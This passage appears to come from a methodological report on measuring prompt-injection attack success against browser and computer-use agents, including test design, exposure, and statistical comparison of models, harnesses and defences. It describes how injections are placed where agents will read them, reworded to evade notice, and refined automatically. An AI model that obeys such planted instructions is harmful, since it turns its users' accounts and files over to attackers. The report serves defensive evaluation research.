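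Some agents left the page they were started on to check that they were in the right forum and then came back, which used up steps. Liao and colleagues therefore reworded the user's requests. In the end-to-end version, the user asks the agent to install a package using the relevant post in a named forum. In the decoupled version, the user says that the instructions are in "this post".

A benchmark that starts from a pre-filled conversation needs no website or navigation. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes one such benchmark, IPI Arena, whose results Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use in their own reports. It has 41 scenarios: 18 on tool use, 15 on coding and eight on computer use. Each is a conversation filled in up to the point where the model has to respond. If the model calls a tool, another language model makes up the result.

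The planted text is already in the conversation, so the model can't miss it and the test meets even the strictest criterion for exposure. This also suits attackers that try many injections, since none are wasted on runs where the agent never reaches the injection. Damianakis and Psounis allowed one version of their attacker up to 529 attempts per scenario. However, the model under test didn't write the earlier part of the conversation, and only eight of the scenarios resemble what a browser agent does. To succeed, an attack must also meet all of a scenario's criteria, of which there are up to four. These often require the agent to hide the injection and the harmful action from the user, so an agent that does the damage and then mentions it may count as having resisted.

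The OpenClaw study *Your Agent, Their Asset* uses a two-phase design that can skip more of the attack. The first phase tests whether the agent accepts the planted content. The second starts from an already compromised state and tests whether the agent carries out the harmful action. In the boiler example, the second phase would start the agent with a saved note giving the stranger's address as the user's new email address.

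The second phase therefore measures only the last stage of the attack. Multiplying its success rate by the acceptance rate from the first phase estimates the success rate of the whole attack, but only if the tester's note resembles the one the agent would have saved.

### Planting the injection where the agent will look

Another option is to keep the starting point and plant the injection in something the agent has to read. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compares two suites that differ in this way. In the separated suite of 42 tasks adapted from WASP, the agent can finish the user's task without reading the injection. In the interleaved suite of 65 tasks adapted from the work of Liao and colleagues, the injection is in the same post, document or chat message as the instructions the user needs, and it presents the harmful action as a required first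 step.

| Computer-use agent without added defences | ASR, separated | ASR, interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (any of three runs) | 4.8% (2 of 42) | 46.2% (30 of 65) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (one run) | 7.1% (3 of 42) | 38.5% (25 of 65) |

GPT-5.6-Luna completed 97.6% of the users' tasks in the separated suite, so general weakness doesn't explain its low ASR of 7.1% there. But it could have completed those tasks without reading the injections, so the low ASR isn't good evidence of resistance either.

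Exposure alone can't explain the gap between the suites, because they also differ in their sites, attacker goals and wording. Seip and colleagues rewrote the interleaved injections to make them harder to recognise, for instance by removing the capital letters and the opening calls for attention. The user's request also differs, and an agent asked to follow the instructions in a post has more reason to obey whatever the post contains.

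The decoupled tests by Liao and colleagues show how much the request can matter when every run starts at the injection. Attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 47.5% of the time when the user made a vague request to install or configure something, and 38.5% of the time when the request was detailed. When the user only wanted to be told the command and would run it herself, no attack succeeded, though this test used only injections in ordinary language, not code. In the same test, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 37.0% of the time. An interleaved suite therefore measures resistance in situations where the agent expects to take instructions from the page, which is a high-risk case rather than a typical one.

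Interleaving doesn't guarantee exposure. Seip and colleagues wrote some of the user requests so specifically that the agent could almost do the task without looking at the screen. If the user names the package, the version and the command, a capable agent might open a terminal and never read the post. Vaguer requests make exposure more likely, but they also make the agent more dependent on the attacker's text. Testers who use interleaved tasks should still log exposure.

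If a tester doesn't want to redesign the tasks, she can find out where the agent goes and plant the injection there. Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, automate this for browser agents. Their system works in these steps:

1. It runs the agent on the user's task with no attack and records the pages and elements the agent encounters.
2. It ranks those elements by how visible they are to the agent, whether an ordinary user could edit them, and how much text they can hold before something cuts it off.
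3. It puts a placeholder in the best element and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder turns up in the model's input.
4. It cuts the recording at that point, swaps in one candidate injection after another, and asks the model only for its next response.
5. It plants a promising candidate on the site and runs the whole task from the beginning.

The fourth step is a small decoupled test, with the advantage that the conversation comes from the agent's own run. It can show that an injection diverts the model, but only the full run can show whether the agent completes the attacker's goal. If the full run fails, a language model checks whether the injection appeared in the agent's input. The system rewrites the injection if it appeared, and otherwise tries the next element on the list.

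An agent can reach the right site and still never see the injection. On a busy forum, injections in new posts worked poorly because other posts soon buried them and the agent never saw them. Injections worked best in replies to posts that the agent was going to read.

Syros and colleagues also compared their attacks with a fixed WASP template, using 10 runs on each of three sites. Their attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. The difference reflects both better placement and better wording, and they included only attacker goals that their system had already achieved at least once. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how much the choice of injection point contributes.

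Choosing injection points from recorded runs doesn't guarantee exposure, since an agent may take a different path next time. Wang and colleagues' undefended agents missed several injections placed this way. The method also assumes an attacker who knows the user's task and can run his own copy of the agent on it before posting anything. The stranger in the boiler example would instead have to guess which thread the user's agent was about to read.

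### Decoupled and end-to-end results for the same agents

Liao and colleagues ran three configurations of computer-use agents on the same 50 tasks, both starting them at the injection and making them navigate there (end-to-end). They sorted the end-to-end outcomes by hand, so we can also calculate the ASR among the runs that reached the injection.

| Agent | Decoupled ASR | End-to-end ASR | End-to-end runs that reached the injection | ASR among those runs (calculated) |
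|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 46 of 50 | 11% |
| Operator, ignoring its requests for confirmation | 94% | 42% | 39 of 50 | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 100% | 50% | 35 of 50 | 71% |

Liao and colleagues picked the 50 tasks because they had the highest ASRs across agents in the decoupled tests. On all 864 examples, the decoupled ASRs were far lower, at 7.6%, 30.9% and 42.9%. The 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore applies only to the attacks that worked best.

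Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two settings largely to limited ability, such as failing to navigate to the right page. This explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet quite well, since most of the failed end-to-end attacks on it failed because it got lost or couldn't finish, but it fits Operator less well. When Operator ignored its own requests for confirmation, 29 attacks failed. It got lost in 11 of them, failed to finish the attack in two, and ignored the injection and carried on with the user's task in the other 16. With the confirmation requests in force, Operator's safety and permission checks stopped most of the attacks.

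Navigation can't account for the whole gap for any of them. Even if every run that got lost had ended in a successful attack, the end-to-end ASRs would have been 18%, 64% and 80%, still well below the decoupled figures. Four other differences between the settings probably contribute:

- **Selection.** The tasks were chosen for their high ASRs in decoupled runs. Some of those ASRs will have been high partly by chance, and they would tend to fall in any new set of runs.
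- **Number of attempts.** In the decoupled tests, an attack normally counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while the end-to-end breakdown gives a single outcome for each task.
- **Wording.** The user's requests were different.
- **Steps.** Agents had 10 steps in decoupled runs and 50 in end-to-end runs.

Allowing more attempts can raise the ASR considerably. Besides the share of attacks that succeeded in at least one of three runs, Liao and colleagues report the shares that succeeded in at least two and in all three. The mean of these three rates is the average success rate of a single run. On the full benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ASR of 42.9% when any of three runs counts, but a single-run average of 32.3%. For Operator without confirmation, the figures are 30.9% and 17.8%. The difference may be smaller on the 50 selected tasks, since attacks that work nearly every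 time gain little from extra attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried and failed to finish seven attacks end-to-end, but it had completed all seven in decoupled runs with a fifth of the step limit. This also suggests that something other than ability contributed to the failures.

The comparison shows that these attacks can succeed when the agent has to find the injection by itself, and that the end-to-end ASR of a poor navigator understates how often they would succeed if it navigated better. It doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from navigation, because too much else changed.

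The same work has no decoupled results for the newer Claude models, but the starting point may matter less for some of them. Claude 4.6 Opus reached the injection in all 50 end-to-end runs, though its true rate of failing to reach it could still be as high as about 7%. For an agent like that, an end-to-end test gives nearly as many exposed runs as a decoupled one, without an artificial start.

### What a decoupled run leaves out

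An agent that starts at the post lacks the record it would have built up by navigating there, of which pages it opened and why. This could make it easier to attack, because the injection is one of the first things it reads and there is little else to keep it on the user's task. It could also make it harder to attack, because the agent might be suspicious of a page it doesn't remember opening. The agents that left the page to check where they were show that the missing record can change behaviour. A tester can reduce the problem by replaying the agent's own clean run up to the injection, as Hashmi and colleagues do in their simulated web.

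A decoupled test can also give too much weight to pages that the agent would hardly ever reach. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the agent reaches the injection in task $i$, and $r_i$ the probability that the attack then succeeds. If starting at the injection doesn't itself change the agent's behaviour, the two kinds of test estimate

$$\text{decoupled ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{exposure-conditioned ASR} = \frac{\sum_i e_i r_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

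Suppose that in half of the tasks the agent reaches the injection 90% of the time, and the attack then succeeds 20% of the time. In the other half, the injection is deep inside the site, so the agent reaches it 10% of the time, and the attack then succeeds 60% of the time. The decoupled ASR is 40%, but the exposure-conditioned ASR is 24%, because most exposures happen in the tasks where the attack succeeds less often. Both are correct, but the first weights every task equally, while the second weights each task by how often the agent reaches the injection.

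The overall ASR in this example is 12%, but multiplying the decoupled ASR by the average exposure rate of 50% gives a prediction of 20%. To combine the two kinds of test, a tester has to multiply the two rates for each task and then average the results.

A decoupled test, which starts the agent at a chosen injection, also can't measure how navigation affects the real risk. An agent that wanders through unrelated pages may miss the stranger's post, but it may also come across injections that a more direct agent would never see.

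A short step limit causes a further problem, which the tester can avoid by allowing more steps. An agent that spends several of its 10 steps on the attack may have too few left for the user's task. In the decoupled tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96.8% of the users' tasks under attack in a general-purpose harness, but its computer-use version completed only 77.2%. Liao and colleagues had confirmed that both could finish the tasks within 10 steps without an injection. They attribute the gap to the computer-use version performing a single click or keystroke per step, while the general-purpose harness can combine several. In the end-to-end runs they examined, which allowed 50 steps, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished the user's task every time the attack succeeded. Utility under attack from a decoupled test can therefore reflect the step limit more than the attack. The limit may also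 have lowered the success rate of long attacks, such as stealing a file and posting it on the forum.

### Forcing exposure without forcing the outcome

A test that guarantees the agent sees the injection should still leave it free to resist. Agent Security Bench, a benchmark for agents that call tools, originally forced the attacker's tools on the agent. When a re-analysis removed the forced tools, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 70% to 9.25%. Most of the original figure therefore depended on the forced tools, and it should not be read as the rate at which agents choose to follow injections.

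If the agent can't reach the attacker's goal without those tools, removing them makes the attack impossible, so the lower ASR is weak evidence of resistance. The agent should have the tool the attack needs wherever a real agent would, but it should have to choose to use it.

Seip and colleagues follow this principle in a third suite of 78 tasks, in which the attack replaces a value that the user needs. In one task, the user wants her agent to give a teammate, Alice Kim, access to a project. An attacker with a similar account name has filed a request to be added instead. The agent has to deal with such requests to do its job, but it can also find the right account name on the site and in the user's contact book. If it could find only the attacker's account, it could complete the task only by adding that account, and the attack would almost automatically count as a success.

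To detect this fault, the tester can run a control that keeps the starting point, tools and page the same but replaces the injection with harmless text. If the attacker's goal is still met, the setup is causing it. The agent should also be able to finish the user's task from that starting point without doing anything for the attacker, because the test counts that outcome as resistance.

### Which starting point to use

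A tester should use decoupled runs to measure how well an agent resists injections, or to predict what an upgrade to its navigation might expose. To estimate how often attacks on the agent would succeed today, she should use end-to-end runs and count those in which it never reaches the injection as failed attacks.

When the budget allows, an evaluator should test the same tasks with both decoupled runs, which start the agent at the injection, and end-to-end runs, which make it navigate there. Both should use the same request wording, number of runs per task and definition of success. The step limit should leave a decoupled run about as many steps after the injection as an end-to-end run would have left. The evaluator should also record which end-to-end runs expose the agent to the injection. If the attack succeeds about as often in a task's exposed end-to-end runs as in its decoupled runs,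 the artificial start probably does little harm. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the missing history is a likely reason, and replaying the agent's own clean runs would be a better way to start it.

End-to-end runs take longer than decoupled ones, but decoupling can save less time than expected because it shortens only the agent's run, and the websites still have to be set up and reset. In one representative attack search by Syros and colleagues, which took about 15 minutes, running the agent took just over five minutes and setting up and resetting the websites took slightly longer.

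An evaluator who can't run every task end-to-end should draw a random sample of tasks before seeing any decoupled results. Choosing the tasks with the highest decoupled attack success rates is a good way to test whether the worst attacks still work when the agent has to navigate to the injection, but the resulting rate won't represent the whole benchmark.

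## Comparing models, harnesses and defences on equal terms

Conditioning on exposure stops an agent from getting credit for injections it never reached. But each agent's attack success rate then covers a different set of tasks, because it includes only the runs in which that agent reached the injection. A weak agent mostly reaches injections on easy tasks. If attacks also succeed less often on easy tasks, the weak agent will still look more resistant than it is.

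### Two equally susceptible agents

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, each with an injection. Two agents are equally susceptible: once either reaches an injection, the attack succeeds 20% of the time on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. The strong agent reaches every injection, but the weak agent reaches only 45 on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
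|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on easy tasks | 9 of 45 reached | 10 of 50 reached |
| Successful attacks on hard tasks | 3 of 5 reached | 30 of 50 reached |
| Overall ASR | 12% | 40% |
| Exposure-conditioned ASR | 24% (12 of 50) | 40% (40 of 100) |

Conditioning on exposure shrinks the gap from 28 percentage points to 16, but the true difference in susceptibility is zero. The remaining 16 points come entirely from the mix of tasks, because easy tasks make up 90% of the weak agent's exposed runs and 50% of the strong agent's.

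Harnesses and defences can also affect the tasks on which an agent reaches the injection. For example, MELON, one of the two defences that tied in the AppWorld tests, may have ended some runs before the agent reached it. Excluding tasks that an agent can't do, as WebTrap Farm does with its paired tasks, also gives each agent's attack success rate its own denominator.

Researchers often want to compare treatments while adjusting for something that happened after the treatment, but Frangakis and Rubin (2002) explain in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* that the standard adjustments don't estimate a causal effect. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) add that comparing only units with the same observed value of such a variable is valid if that value is essentially random, given the treatment and the units' known characteristics. Exposure isn't random in the example, because the weak agent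 misses the injection in 90% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones.

### Survivors in a clinical trial

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, works through the same problem for a trial in which some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. He uses invented and deliberately extreme numbers:

| Share of patients | Who they are | Score if treated | Score if untreated |
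|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Survive either way | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Survive only if treated | 600 | None |
| 20% | Survive only if untreated | None | 800 |
| 20% | Die either way | None | None |

The treatment raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points among patients who survive either way, the only group with a score under both conditions. Treated survivors still average only 700, compared with 750 for untreated survivors, because the treatment also keeps alive a large group of sicker patients. Similarly, the strong agent's ASR is high because that agent reaches the hard tasks that the weak agent misses.

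Principal stratification sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, instead of by whether they survived the one they got. The treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to, so comparing treatments within a group is fair. The names in the table below come from *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*.

| In the trial | In a comparison of two agents | Number in the example |
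|---|---|---|
| Patient | Task with its injection | 100 |
| Treatment or control | Strong agent or weak agent | |
| Survival | Exposure | |
| Quality of life | Whether the attack succeeds | |
| Always-survivors | Tasks on which both agents reach the injection | 50 |
| Protected | Tasks on which only the strong agent reaches it | 50 |
| Harmed | Tasks on which only the weak agent reaches it | 0 |
| Never-survivors | Tasks on which neither agent reaches it | 0 |

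*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes truncation, where the outcome doesn't exist (a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure), from censoring, where the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. A run that misses the injection is usually closer to censoring, because the tester can start the agent at the injection and see what it does. It is closer to truncation if the agent can't perform the attacker's action at all. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether an agent that can't operate a download button would have resisted downloading a file.

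Trial researchers sometimes avoid the problem by combining death and quality of life into one score. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that this gives a well-defined causal effect but mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. Overall ASR similarly combines whether an agent reaches the injection with whether it then follows it.

Rubin shows how such a score can mislead. If his four groups were equal in size and death counted as zero, the treatment's average effect would be zero, since (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0. He warns that this result would be especially deceptive for healthier patients in future, most of whom would survive with or without the treatment. An agent's old overall ASR is misleading in the same way after an upgrade that lets the agent reach more injections.

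### Comparing the tasks that both agents reached

The simplest remedy is to compare the agents only on tasks where both reached the injection. In the example, these are the 45 easy and 5 hard tasks where the weak agent reached it. The strong agent's expected ASR on these tasks is also 24%, so the false difference disappears.

This remedy is much easier to use with agents than with patients, because a tester can reset the website and run the second agent on the same task. In the panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objects that nobody knows which people belong to such a group. A patient gets only one treatment, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

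An agent may reach an injection in one run and miss it in the next, but the comparison stays fair if the two agents' runs are independent. Let $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ be the probabilities that agents A and B reach the injection in task $i$, and let $r_i^A$ and $r_i^B$ be the probabilities that the attack then succeeds. On the shared tasks, the two rates estimate

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i^A e_i^B\, r_i^A}{\sum_i e_i^A e_i^B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i e_i^A e_i^B\, r_i^B}{\sum_i e_i^A e_i^B}$$

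Both agents' results get the same weight on every task, so any difference must come from how they respond to the injections.

The comparison reveals little about tasks that the weak agent rarely reaches. Suppose attacks succeeded every time the weak agent reached a hard task, instead of 60% of the time. Its ASR on the shared tasks would be 28%, only four points above the strong agent's. If it could reach all 100 injections, its ASR would be 60% against the strong agent's 40%, a gap of 20 points.

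The shared set also shrinks as the tester adds agents. If three agents each reached half of the injections independently, all three would reach the injection in only one task in eight. Comparing the agents in pairs keeps more data, but each pair has its own set of tasks, so the results may not combine into one ranking.

### Standardising the mix of tasks

Instead of discarding tasks, the tester can calculate the ASR separately for easy and hard tasks and combine the results in fixed proportions. With $S_g$ successful attacks in $E_g$ exposed runs in group $g$, and weights $w_g$ that add up to one,

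$$\text{standardised ASR} = \sum_g w_g\, \frac{S_g}{E_g}$$

With half the weight on each group, the weak agent's rate is 0.5 × 9/45 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 40%, and the strong agent's is also 40%. Survey researchers call this kind of reweighting poststratification, and *A causal inference framework for poststratification* notes that the mix must be known in both the sample and the target population. The tester chooses the target population. If real users gave their agents nine easy tasks for every hard one, the standardised ASR would be 24% for both agents.

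Standardising assumes that, within each group, the injections an agent reached resemble the ones it missed. This assumption fails if the labels are too coarse. The weak agent may reach the injection in five of the hard tasks because they are the easiest of the 50, and attacks on them may succeed less often. If only one of the five attacks had succeeded, the standardised ASR would be 20%. Grouping tasks more finely helps, for example by the number of pages between the starting point and the injection. The tester should define the groups without looking at the attack results.

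The five hard runs also add a lot of noise, since each represents ten hard tasks. One more or one fewer successful attack among them would move the standardised ASR by 10 points. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 of 5 is about 23% to 88%, so even if the 20% rate on easy tasks were exact, the standardised ASR could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

The tester would need at least 23 exposed runs on hard tasks to estimate the standardised ASR to within 10 points. If the agent reaches the injection in one run out of ten, that means about 230 attacked runs. If it never reaches a hard injection, the standardised ASR is undefined, because the rate for hard tasks is 0/0.

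### Bounds that assume less

A tester who doesn't want to assume anything about the missed injections can calculate the two extremes. At one extreme, the agent would have resisted every injection it missed. At the other, every one of those attacks would have succeeded:

$$\frac{S}{N} \;\le\; \text{ASR if the agent had reached every injection} \;\le\; \frac{S + (N-E)}{N}$$

For the weak agent, the bounds are 12% (12/100) and 62% (62/100). The strong agent always reached the injection, so both its bounds are 40%. Because 40% lies between 12% and 62%, these results can't show which agent is more resistant.

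The lower bound equals the overall ASR. The gap between the bounds equals the share of runs that missed the injection, so the bounds are least useful for the weakest agents. They account for missed injections but not for chance variation in the runs. Decoupled runs can narrow the bounds by supplying the missing results, if starting the agent at the injection doesn't change its behaviour. In the example, the weak agent missed 5 easy injections and 45 hard ones. About 28 of these 50 attacks would succeed if the agent reached them. Adding these to the 12 observed successes gives 40 of 100, the correct answer.

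Lee published a different kind of bound in 2009, in a study of job training and wages. As *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions* (2021) explains, training can change who has a job as well as what they earn, so employed people in the trained and untrained groups aren't comparable even after random assignment. Lee's bounds apply to people who would have a job either way, and they assume that training never keeps anyone from having a job (monotonicity). The upper and lower bounds come from assuming that these people are the highest or lowest earners among the trained people with jobs.

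Lee's approach is useful when a reader has two agents' totals but no results for individual tasks. Here, monotonicity means that the strong agent reaches every injection that the weak agent reaches. The reader then knows that 50 of the strong agent's 100 exposed tasks are shared, but not which 50. They might include all 40 successful attacks on the strong agent or none of them, so its ASR on the shared tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, compared with the weak agent's 24%.

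*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that background information about the units can tighten the bounds. If the reader also has separate totals for easy and hard tasks, the shared set must contain 45 of the strong agent's easy tasks and 5 of its hard ones. Between 5 and 10 attacks succeeded on those easy tasks and between 0 and 5 on the hard ones, which narrows the range to between 10% and 30%. Results for each task would give the exact figure.

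Monotonicity can fail even in the study that introduced Lee bounds. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) reanalyses Lee's data on 9,145 applicants to Job Corps, an American training programme, and finds that the assumption doesn't hold. Under a weaker assumption, the basic bounds become much wider and include zero. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs an example in which even a small departure from monotonicity can produce bounds that exclude the true effect.

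Browser agents can easily violate the assumption, since a strong agent may finish its task without opening the page that contains the injection, while a weak one opens it by mistake. A tester with results for each task can check for this by counting the injections that only the weak agent reached.

### A regression across harnesses and models

Wu and colleagues compared six harnesses and seven models, or 42 combinations, using a mixed-effects logistic regression. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, while allowing some tasks to be more dangerous than others. In the usual notation, if $Y_{thm}$ is 1 when the attack in task $t$ succeeds against harness $h$ with model $m$,

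$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y_{thm}=1)}{\Pr(Y_{thm}=0)} = \alpha + \beta_h + \gamma_m + \delta_{hm} + \kappa_{c(t)} + u_t$$

The terms $\beta_h$ and $\gamma_m$ represent the harness and the model. The interaction, $\delta_{hm}$, allows a harness to perform better with some models than with others, and $\kappa_{c(t)}$ represents the kind of attack. The random intercept, $u_t$, makes all attacks in one task more or less likely to succeed. This regression would compare the weak and strong agents mostly within tasks, which would remove most of the false difference between them.

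| Effect | Degrees of freedom | $\chi^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 5 | 331.17 | $1.97 \times 10^{-69}$ |
| Model | 6 | 437.63 | $2.25 \times 10^{-91}$ |
| Harness × model | 30 | 299.81 | $2.88 \times 10^{-46}$ |

All three $p$-values are below $10^{-45}$, so chance is not a credible explanation for the differences. The values are this small partly because the sample is large, with up to 21,210 outcomes (505 tasks × 42 combinations) before exclusions. The $p$-values don't measure how large the differences are.

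The interaction matters most to someone choosing a harness, because the best choice depends on the model. With GPT-4o, agents avoided the unsafe action in 83.79% of the counted cases in Agent-E and 61.94% in Skyvern 1.0. With Claude Opus 4.5, the order reversed, with 75.19% in Agent-E and 91.55% in Skyvern 1.0. (These figures, like the regression, pool all three kinds of attack.)

The regression leaves out capability failures, so it assumes that, after adjustment for the other terms, these cases would have turned out like the ones that remain. It also assumes that a dangerous task raises the odds of a successful attack equally for every harness and model. The first assumption is more doubtful, so Wu and colleagues ran two further analyses.

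Wu and colleagues also fitted the same kind of regression to whether a case was counted or excluded, and they present this as a check that the exclusions didn't drive their main result. Harness, model and their interaction all had significant effects, with $p$ below $10^{-31}$. But this shows that the exclusions depend on the harness and the model, which makes selection bias possible.

The other analysis is a more direct test. It adds back the capability failures under extreme assumptions about how they would have turned out, and all three effects remain significant, with $p$ below $10^{-39}$. This is good evidence that harnesses differ in security overall, but it doesn't establish that any particular harness is safer than another.

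The published rates for Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 show why. The calculated bounds below count all of a harness's capability failures first as defences, then as successful attacks.

| Harness | Capability failures | ASR if all were defences | ASR if all were successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 38.7% | 12.4% | 51.1% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 14.8% | 35.8% | 50.5% |

Whether Agent-E is safer than Skyvern 2.0 depends on what is assumed about the tasks Agent-E couldn't do. It is far safer under one extreme assumption and slightly worse under the other.

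A tester can judge that assumption by calculating how often attacks would have to succeed in the missing cases to remove the advantage. Suppose attacks would have succeeded in Skyvern 2.0's capability failures at its observed rate of 41.99%. For the two harnesses to tie, attacks would then have to succeed in about 76% of Agent-E's capability failures, compared with 20.24% of its cases that counted. A difference that large is possible but seems unlikely, so Agent-E is probably safer against these attacks. A comparison on shared tasks would be stronger evidence, and the completion rates imply that at least 47% of task and model combinations count for both harnesses.

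### Uneven coverage in INFUSE

Tasks can also be missing from a comparison because researchers didn't run them. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, not browser agents, with 40 tasks and 56 attacks. They ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for the injection. That restriction is the same for every model, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the number of runs per model also varied, from 94 to 1,977.

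Their main ASR comes from a language model that judges whether the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so it is closer to a diversion rate than a completion rate. Averaged over the available models, this ASR ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. A model's ASR therefore depends heavily on which tasks it ran.

Most of the missing results are for the later tasks. Each of the first 20 tasks has results from 18 or 19 models, and each of the last 20 from 12 to 16. The average ASR is about 24% on the first 20 tasks and 12% on the last 20, though some of this difference could come from which models are missing. Models missing results for many of the later tasks will therefore tend to look more vulnerable than models tested on all 40. Nguyen and colleagues don't fill in the missing combinations of model and task, and they warn readers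 to consider coverage when comparing tasks.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model with only 94 runs, had an ASR of 20.2%, close to the 19.6% average for all models. On attacks 101 to 120, which Nguyen and colleagues used for a separate test of harnesses, its ASR was 53.0%. Five comparable results from four other models were between 1 and 13 points higher on those attacks. The mix of attacks may explain part of Gemini's much larger rise. But even without an attack, the model completed only 32.5% of the user's tasks in the main test, which suggests that something else interfered with those runs.

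Uneven coverage may also explain an apparent failure of one defence. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on ten tasks with high ASRs. Input transformation, in which a model rewrites the agent's input as neutral information, seemed to raise the ASR by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. But for these models the defended runs covered seven of the ten tasks, while the undefended runs apparently covered all ten.

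The three missing tasks were the safest of the ten. In the main results, the average ASR is 43.0% on the other seven tasks and 36.7% on all ten. This 6.3-point difference is larger than either apparent increase. The main results include other models and attacks, so the calculation doesn't prove that the increases are false. Still, the increases aren't good evidence that the defence backfires.

Comparing two harnesses on the same attacks can change which one appears more vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in their usual harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Across all replays, 18.9% of 122 attacks succeeded in Claude Code and 21.2% of 118 in Codex CLI. Of the 90 attacks replayed in both, 22.2% succeeded in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI, reversing the order.

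They tested the difference between matched cases with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two harnesses gave different results. The published statistic fits 13 attacks that succeeded only in Claude Code and 9 that succeeded only in Codex CLI. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance ($p$ = 0.52), so these results don't show that either harness is safer.

These replays are weaker evidence of how the new harnesses compare with the original one. Nguyen and colleagues chose attacks that had already succeeded in the original harness, and some would probably have failed if repeated there. A fair comparison of harnesses should select tasks in which both agents reached the injection, whether or not the attack succeeded.

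Giving every model the same spending limit can also make a comparison unfair, because an expensive model can take fewer steps than a cheap one before reaching the limit. Each INFUSE task had a cost limit of between $1 and $3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to runs that stopped at the cost limit and warn against reading it as robustness. A tester who wants to compare resistance should give every agent enough steps to reach the injection and finish the attack.

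### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeating every task with different random seeds gives more runs, but runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. With $m$ runs of each task and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten runs of each of 50 tasks give 500 runs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, these provide only as much information as about 91 independent runs, and further repeats could never raise that number above 100. Adding new hard tasks would therefore help much more than repeating the weak agent's five. Ten exposed runs of each of those five would give 50 runs but only about as much information as nine independent ones.

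To get an interval that allows for this clustering, the tester can resample whole tasks instead of single runs. She draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps every run of each drawn task for both agents, and recalculates the difference between their ASRs. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Keeping the agents' runs together preserves the benefit of testing them on the same tasks. The method works badly with very few tasks, because resampling can't show how the agents would perform on tasks unlike those in the sample.

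Tasks that share an attack or a template should also stay together. WASP builds its 84 cases from only 21 attacker goals, so the tester should resample goals rather than cases. WebTrap Farm's 160 malicious user requests come from 40 basic requests, each worded in four ways. The regression by Wu and colleagues gives every task its own intercept but doesn't link the four versions of a request, so its $p$-values are probably somewhat too small. Because they are below $10^{-45}$, linking the versions is unlikely to change the conclusion that harnesses and models differ, but it could matter for a close comparison between two harnesses or two models.

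## Comparing results from mock pages, website replicas and the live web

The same agent can have different attack success rates in different test environments even if its resistance to injection stays the same. Environments differ in how closely they resemble the live web in content, layout and behaviour. In a more realistic environment, an agent usually has to do more before it reaches an injection, so it has more chances to get lost, run out of steps or finish early.

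### How the agent meets the injection

The simplest environment is a single mock page. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a small travel site called City-Explorer, posted malicious comments on it, and gave four browser agents tasks such as summarising the page. The agents had to process the page that held the comments, so exposure was close to certain. Attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the intended harm. Those rates apply once an agent has the page open, so they don't show how often an agent would get there.

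A replica is a working copy of a whole site on the tester's own server. WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, includes replicas of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. On a replica, the agent often has to log in, search and choose the right link before it reaches the injection. Replicas are still simpler than the live web. Syros and colleagues point out that WebArena's sites don't interact, so they can't capture workflows that run from one application to another. *WebForge* (2026), which generates websites for testing browser agents, adds pop-ups, cookie-consent dialogs and network delays because replicas like WebArena's leave them out.

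In early runs of WASP, Evtimov and colleagues found that Firefox's offer to save a password distracted the Claude desktop agent, so they added instructions to keep it on task. A live site can end a run before the agent reaches the injection by blocking automated visitors, asking for a login code, or changing its layout after the tester has written the task.

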